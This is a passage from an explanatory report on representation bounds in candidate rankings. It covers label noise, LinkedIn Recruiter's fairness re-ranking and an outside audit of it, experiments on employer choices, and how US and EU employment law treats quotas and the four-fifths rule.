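| Synthetic | At most 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Images | At most 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Chess players | About 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

In the synthetic data, 40% of the minority labels and 10% of the majority labels were wrong. Sorting by utility with no fairness constraint scored 0.75, so under strict bounds the label-based algorithms made the ranking less fair than it was without constraints. The advantage of using probabilities depended on the difference in error rates between the groups. The new method scored 12% higher than two of the label-based algorithms when the rates differed by 20 percentage points, but about the same when they differed by 5.

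The method also did best on the images and chess players, although the probabilities there were poor. Of the chess players given more than a 75% chance of being non-White men, only 31% were. An algorithm with the true labels scored above 0.99 in all three tests, so most of the remaining unfairness came from not knowing the groups.

These results support using probabilities, but not the theorem's guarantee, because the experiments replaced 12 × log(2np/δ) with 1/20. This makes the margin more than a thousand times smaller, so γ is only about 2% for a maximum of five.

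### Measuring balance without everyone's label

A platform can check whether its rankings are balanced without knowing who belongs to which group. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, build on a standard correction for labelling errors. If a tool labels a fraction s of women and a fraction f of men as women, then

true share of women = (labelled share − f) / (s − f).

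For the electricians, 32% are labelled "woman", s is 0.8 and f is 0.2, so the formula gives (0.32 − 0.2)/0.6 = 20%, which is correct. But on a page of ten with one person labelled "woman", it gives −17%. Jaenich and colleagues apply their methods to the top 50 or more results, where chance matters less.

Error rates can also differ from one search to another. Jaenich and colleagues therefore run each search a second time on a separate pool whose labels are known, and measure the tool's errors among those results. They tested this on 97 searches of Wikipedia articles, grouped by location, gender and the age of the topic. With 10,000 labelled articles, their best method was more accurate for all three attributes than counting predicted labels, but the improvement was statistically significant only when there were more than two groups. A platform can use the method to detect that women are missing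 from its results, but not to identify which candidates to move up.

### Blank labels and random shuffling

A platform that is unsure of a group label can guess it or leave it blank. In *FairSplit* (2026), a study of image classification, wrong labels did more harm than missing ones. Without fairness training, the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions was 52.8 percentage points. Fairness training reduced the gap to 28.0 points when 30% of the group labels were missing, but the gap was 53.1 points when 30% were wrong.

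Blank labels are more harmful when they are concentrated in one group. In the voter data, Haiku disproportionately answered "Unknown" for older Black voters. Together with its labelling errors, this widened the apparent age gap between White and Black voters from 4.3 years to about 10. A platform that dropped unlabelled candidates from its rankings could exclude people its minimums are meant to protect.

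Another option is to do without labels. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) starts from a ranking by quality and draws a random reordering of it with probability proportional to e^(−θd), where d is the reordering's distance from the original and θ controls how much the order changes. This made rankings fairer to groups that were not part of the algorithm's input, but moderately reduced ranking quality.

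However, shuffling can't enforce a minimum. If 20% of a large pool are women, 68% of ten-person pages will have fewer than three women even after a complete shuffle.

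## Effects on hiring, and what the law allows

Representation bounds change which candidates a recruiter sees. There is less evidence that they change who gets hired, and the law treats these two effects differently.

### LinkedIn's test on recruiter searches

The best-known deployment is in LinkedIn Recruiter, which employers use to search LinkedIn's members. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how it worked. For each search, the system calculated the shares of men and women among the members who matched the recruiter's criteria. It used those shares to set the minimum and maximum number of each in every prefix of the results, rounding the minimum down and the maximum up.

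Like the algorithm of Zehlike and colleagues, LinkedIn's fills the list from the top, but it also enforces maximums and handles more than two groups. It always meets the minimums for up to three groups. With four or more, it can miss a minimum because it may give early positions to groups that could have been placed later.

LinkedIn tested the rule for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw the re-ranked results, and the other half saw candidates sorted by score:

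| | Sorted by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Worse-represented gender's share of the top 100, relative to its target | about 77% | about 99% |
| Messages sent to candidates, and messages accepted | (baseline) | No significant change |

A search counted as representative only if every prefix met the minimum, so a single prefix below it was enough to fail the search. This makes the 33% look worse than it is, and the second row better shows the size of the change. LinkedIn then extended the rule to all Recruiter users.

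The unchanged number of messages is good evidence that the rule didn't put recruiters off, but it doesn't show whether women benefited. Geyik and colleagues report only the totals, not who received the messages, and the totals would be the same whether recruiters wrote to more women and fewer men or skipped the women the rule moved up.

The rule also takes the set of matching candidates as given. MIT Technology Review (2021) reports that men list more low-proficiency skills than women do. If that helps men match more searches, women's target share is too low before the ranking starts.

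### An outside audit

It is unclear whether LinkedIn still uses the rule. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, audited the search without LinkedIn's knowledge, and they caution that the published descriptions are several years old. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 different queries from New York and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and the labels agreed with their manual checks 95% of the time. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that shows only people within three degrees of connection to the searcher.

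In almost every search where all or nearly all of the results were visible, women held less than their share of the top 25 positions. The gap had nearly disappeared by about position 75.

This pattern could mean that LinkedIn has dropped the rule, but the rule can also produce it. Suppose women are 40% of the matching candidates and the men have higher scores. The algorithm then adds a woman only when the minimum requires one, so the number of women in the top k positions is always 40% of k, rounded down. The top two are both men, which puts women 40 percentage points below their share. The shortfall is always less than one person, so it is under 4 percentage points in the top 25 and under 1 point in the top 100.

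The balance further down the list does not show that the rule is working either, because any list matches its pool once it includes everyone. Six of the eight most complete searches returned fewer than 200 candidates. To settle the question, an auditor would have to check whether the number of women is at least one below their share at any point in the ranking, using gender labels accurate enough for a reliable result.

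According to Behzad and colleagues, LinkedIn's more recent publications emphasise methods that don't use demographic data. The publications also describe a message that tells recruiters when a group is under-represented in their results and suggests changes to the search filters. The auditors never saw this message.

### Fair rankings and simulated employers

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) measured whom people choose, which LinkedIn didn't. They recruited 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to act as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and picked four workers from each list in order of preference. The jobs were moving assistance, event staffing and shopping.

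Every list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half of TaskRabbit's own order. Participants saw that order, a random order or a "fair" order with women at positions 2, 4 and 6. The fair order used LinkedIn's algorithm with a target of 42% women, but it placed women higher than the published rule requires. With that target, women at positions 3, 5 and 8 would satisfy the rule.

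The table gives women's share of participants' choices. Women were 30% of the candidates.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit order | First choice: random | First choice: fair | All four: TaskRabbit order | All four: random | All four: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

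The fair order raised women's share of first choices by 7 to 17 percentage points, but their share of all four choices by only 3 to 5 points. So the fair order matters most to an employer who hires one person. Random order produced more than half of the gain in first choices for every job, which suggests that much of the benefit came simply from moving women off the bottom of the list.

The effect also depended on the candidates' records. In one list, the women's profiles were similar to the men's, but TaskRabbit ranked all three women last. For moving jobs, the fair order raised the women's share of the four choices in that list from 11.9% to 21.6%. In another list, the men had completed far more tasks, and the share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In the third, the women had stronger profiles than most of the men. They already got nearly half of the choices for event staffing, and the fair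 order didn't increase their share. Only about 60 people saw each combination of list, job and order, so differences of a few points within one list may be chance.

Sühr and colleagues also swapped the genders, so that three men competed with seven women. The fair order helped the men too, raising their share of all four choices from 26.2% to 30.9% for moving jobs and by 2 to 3 percentage points for the other jobs.

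The participants weren't recruiters, and they weren't hiring for themselves. All ten candidates fit on one screen, so the study probably understates the effect of position in a real search, where many recruiters never open the second page.

### Balanced slates in fourteen professions

An intervention can change the mix of candidates instead of their order. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, asked more than 4,900 people on Mechanical Turk to recommend four of eight fictional candidates to a friend. They wrote profiles for 14 professions and assigned names and pronouns at random, so the same profile described a man for some participants and a woman for others. Each slate had two, four or six women, with all eight candidates in random order, and about 100 people saw each mix for each profession.

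When half the slate was women, participants showed no significant gender preference in ten of the professions. For example, 50% of the recommended plumbers were women, although women are 3.5% of real plumbers. Among the recommended software engineers, 53% were women.

But participants preferred women as obstetrician-gynaecologists (60% of choices) and nannies (58%), and no mix of candidates removed that preference, which came mostly from female participants. Peng and colleagues also report biases for dermatologists and urologists, where women got 45% and 47% of the choices, but these are less convincing. Nearly all the statistical evidence for urologists comes from six participants who chose no women, when chance would produce one or two such participants. With 14 professions tested, a few results like this are also likely even if nobody is biased.

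The absence of a significant preference in the other professions doesn't prove there was none, because a test on first choices with 100 participants can easily miss a preference of 5 or 10 percentage points. It's also easy to treat candidates equally when the study makes their qualifications equal. As Peng and colleagues point out, a platform can't make women half of the candidates it shows for every plumbing job if almost no plumbers are women.

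### Why a place on the page is not a hire

In the TaskRabbit experiment, every ranking would have met a bound of exactly three women on a page of ten candidates. Yet for moving jobs, women's share of first choices ranged from 10.3% to 27.7%, depending only on the order of the candidates.

Position alone doesn't explain the results either. Where TaskRabbit ranked the three women last, the logarithmic discount would give them 20% of the attention, but they got 1.6% of the first choices for moving jobs, 4.9% for event staffing and 8.1% for shopping. Participants were told that the algorithm took into account how likely candidates were to succeed, so a low position could count against someone even if the participant read their profile.

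The employer's own preferences also affect who is hired. Suppose an employer is twice as likely to choose any given man as any given woman with the same record and position. With three women and seven men on the page, the chance that a woman gets the job is 3/(3 + 2 × 7), or about 18%, instead of 30%. The page would need five women to raise the chance to a third. With no women on the page, the chance is zero, and a minimum can solve that part of the problem.

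Human choices can also offset a skewed list. At Jobindex, the people recruiters contacted were closer to gender balance than those the recommender listed. In the TaskRabbit study, about 12% of a sample of participants wrote that they had deliberately balanced men and women. Some said they had discriminated in one job and made up for it in another. An employer who deliberately balances their choices may stop doing so when shown a more balanced page.

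When language models screen résumés, they choose among candidates before the recruiter does. An article by IBM describes tests in which résumé-screening models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. The newer models that Gao and colleagues tested mostly favoured women or showed no gender gap. Neither set of tests included a representation rule, but the difference in results suggests that a minimum set to correct one model's bias may not correct its replacement's.

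### The four-fifths rule

In the US, the best-known numerical standard for hiring is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. If one group's rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure disadvantages the group. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

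Gorantla and colleagues write that bounds capture the four-fifths rule if every group's minimum in a block is at least four fifths of every other group's maximum. This is wrong unless the groups are the same size, because the rule compares selection rates, not counts.

Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply, and ten of them appear on the page. Bounds of exactly five men and five women satisfy the condition of Gorantla and colleagues. But 6.25% of the men (5/80) and 25% of the women (5/20) are then selected, so the men's selection rate is a quarter of the women's, far below four fifths. Bounds of exactly eight men and two women make both rates 10% but fail the condition, because two is less than four fifths of eight.

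| Women on the page | Women's rate | Men's rate | Lower rate as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 11.25% | 44% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 15% | 8.75% | 58% |
| 5 | 25% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 7 | 35% | 3.75% | 11% |

Only two women passes. Every page within the recruiter's bounds of three to seven women fails, and men are the disadvantaged group. The correct condition divides each bound by the size of the group. For every two groups l and m,

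L(j, l)/n(l) ≥ 4/5 × U(j, m)/n(m),

where n(l) and n(m) are the numbers of applicants in each group. This is just as easy to put into a linear program. A longer shortlist leaves more room. If the employer selects 50 of the 100 applicants, anything from nine to eleven women passes.

A single page of ten candidates is too small for the ratio to mean much by itself, and it's doubtful whether appearing on a page counts as a selection. Behzad and colleagues note that nobody is sure how hiring law applies to online searches, and cite an ongoing lawsuit against Workday, a maker of hiring software. The employer's hires may also fail the test even if the page passes it. For example, an employer who sees eight men and two women and hires four of the men has selected 5% of all the male candidates and none of the women.

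Failing the rule doesn't make a procedure illegal either, because the employer can still defend it by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

### Quotas and targets in US law

The four-fifths rule doesn't authorise an employer to select applicants by group in order to meet the ratio. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers and employment agencies from treating applicants differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and it doesn't require a workforce to match the population. Since 1991 it has also forbidden adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on any of these grounds. If a court regarded a ranking score as such a test, re-ranking by gender could fall under that ban.

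The Supreme Court has allowed some exceptions. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), it upheld a plan that reserved half the places in a factory's training programme for Black workers until their share of the skilled jobs matched the local labour force. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it upheld the promotion of a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75. The agency had set aside no positions for women and treated sex as one factor among several. According to ASE, an employers' association, the Court requires a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job category, and the measure must be temporary, narrowly tailored and not unnecessarily harmful to other employees.

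A permanent bound on every search in every occupation would be unlikely to meet these conditions. A temporary minimum for women in searches for electricians would come closer, although the cases concern an employer's own workforce, not a search platform.

Federal policy moved against such measures in 2025 and 2026. In March 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, issued guidance that unequal treatment can be unlawful in selecting people for interviews, including placing them on a candidate slate. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of majority groups need no stronger evidence of discrimination than anyone else. A man who loses his place because of a maximum on the number of men can therefore sue on the same terms as a woman.

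On June 29, 2026, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* explains that voluntary plans have not become illegal and that the case law stands. Employers can still use the exceptions in *Weber* and *Johnson*, but with more risk.

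The four-fifths rule may be withdrawn next, because the EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC says this would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports the office's argument that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects alone and so push them towards decisions based on race. In the office's view, the law should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

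None of this repeals the Civil Rights Act's provisions on disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but disadvantage a group without good reason. The EEOC acknowledges that under Title VII it can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts, and applicants can still sue over disparate impact.

Wider outreach carries much less legal risk than a quota. An employer can advertise in more places, drop unnecessary job requirements, or search a larger area. These steps bring in more candidates without moving anyone down the ranking because of their group, as long as the employer keeps the job open to everyone.

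### EU law

EU law is more permissive towards measures that favour an under-represented sex, but it distinguishes between offering people an opportunity and giving them the job. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women held less than half of the posts. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because that rule let the employer choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a less qualified woman.

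*Badeck* (2000) is the closest case to a bound on a page. The German state of Hesse required public employers, in fields where women were under-represented, to invite at least as many qualified women as men to interview, or else all the qualified women who applied. The court accepted the rule, reasoning that an interview is an additional opportunity and not a final result. The EEOC's guidance, by contrast, covers places on a slate as well as jobs.

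A platform could not copy the Hesse rule directly into a table of bounds, because a minimum of five women includes the fifth-best woman whether or not she can do the job. To stay close to *Badeck*, the platform would have to restrict the pool to qualified candidates and lower the minimum when there are too few women. The case was also about sex equality in public employment. EU law permits positive action for ethnic minorities too, but each country decides whether to adopt any.

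The EU's best-known numerical target comes from a 2022 directive, which says that large listed companies should have the under-represented sex in at least 40% of non-executive director posts, or 33% of all director posts, by June 30, 2026. Companies that fall short have to compare candidates by clear and neutral criteria, and prefer the under-represented sex when two are equally qualified. The target is not an automatic quota, because the directive allows exceptions and doesn't require a company to appoint a weaker candidate to reach it.

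### For and against numerical bounds

A rule based on counts is easy to check. Geyik and colleagues chose one partly because it was simpler to explain than a statistical test, and because a recruiter who knows the gender mix of a talent pool then sees the same mix in the results. The rule also works with any ranking model. LinkedIn applied it as one of the last steps before showing the results, so engineers could replace the model without redesigning the rule.

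Bounds also work when nobody knows why a list is skewed. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Finding the fault may take years, during which candidates ranked far down the list get no calls.

Bounds can also hide a faulty screening test. Burrows argues for disparate-impact law rather than fixed numbers. Under that law, the question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Suppose an employer ranks electricians by a personality test that has nothing to do with electrical work, and shows the five highest-scoring men and the five highest-scoring women. The page has equal numbers of men and women, but the employer still misses good electricians of both sexes.

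The main moral objection is that someone loses a place because of their group. Supporters can reply that if the scores are biased, the bound only restores places that people had already lost for that reason. But where the scores are accurate, a stronger candidate loses a place through no fault of their own.

The Office of Legal Counsel objects to numerical standards even when they serve only as evidence, because an employer who fears a lawsuit may start hiring to meet them. This incentive is real, but the business necessity defence weakens it, since an employer with a valid test doesn't need balanced results. Without any numerical standard, a test that screens out women for no good reason could go unnoticed, because each rejected woman sees only her own result.

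A platform can also use bounds to detect underrepresentation without enforcing them in the ranking. If women are 20% of the matching candidates but only 5% of those on the first few pages, the platform can check the scores, look for filters that exclude women unnecessarily, and prompt recruiters to widen their searches. No candidate's position then depends on gender, which avoids most of the legal risk. However, women stay at the bottom of the list until someone finds and fixes the cause.
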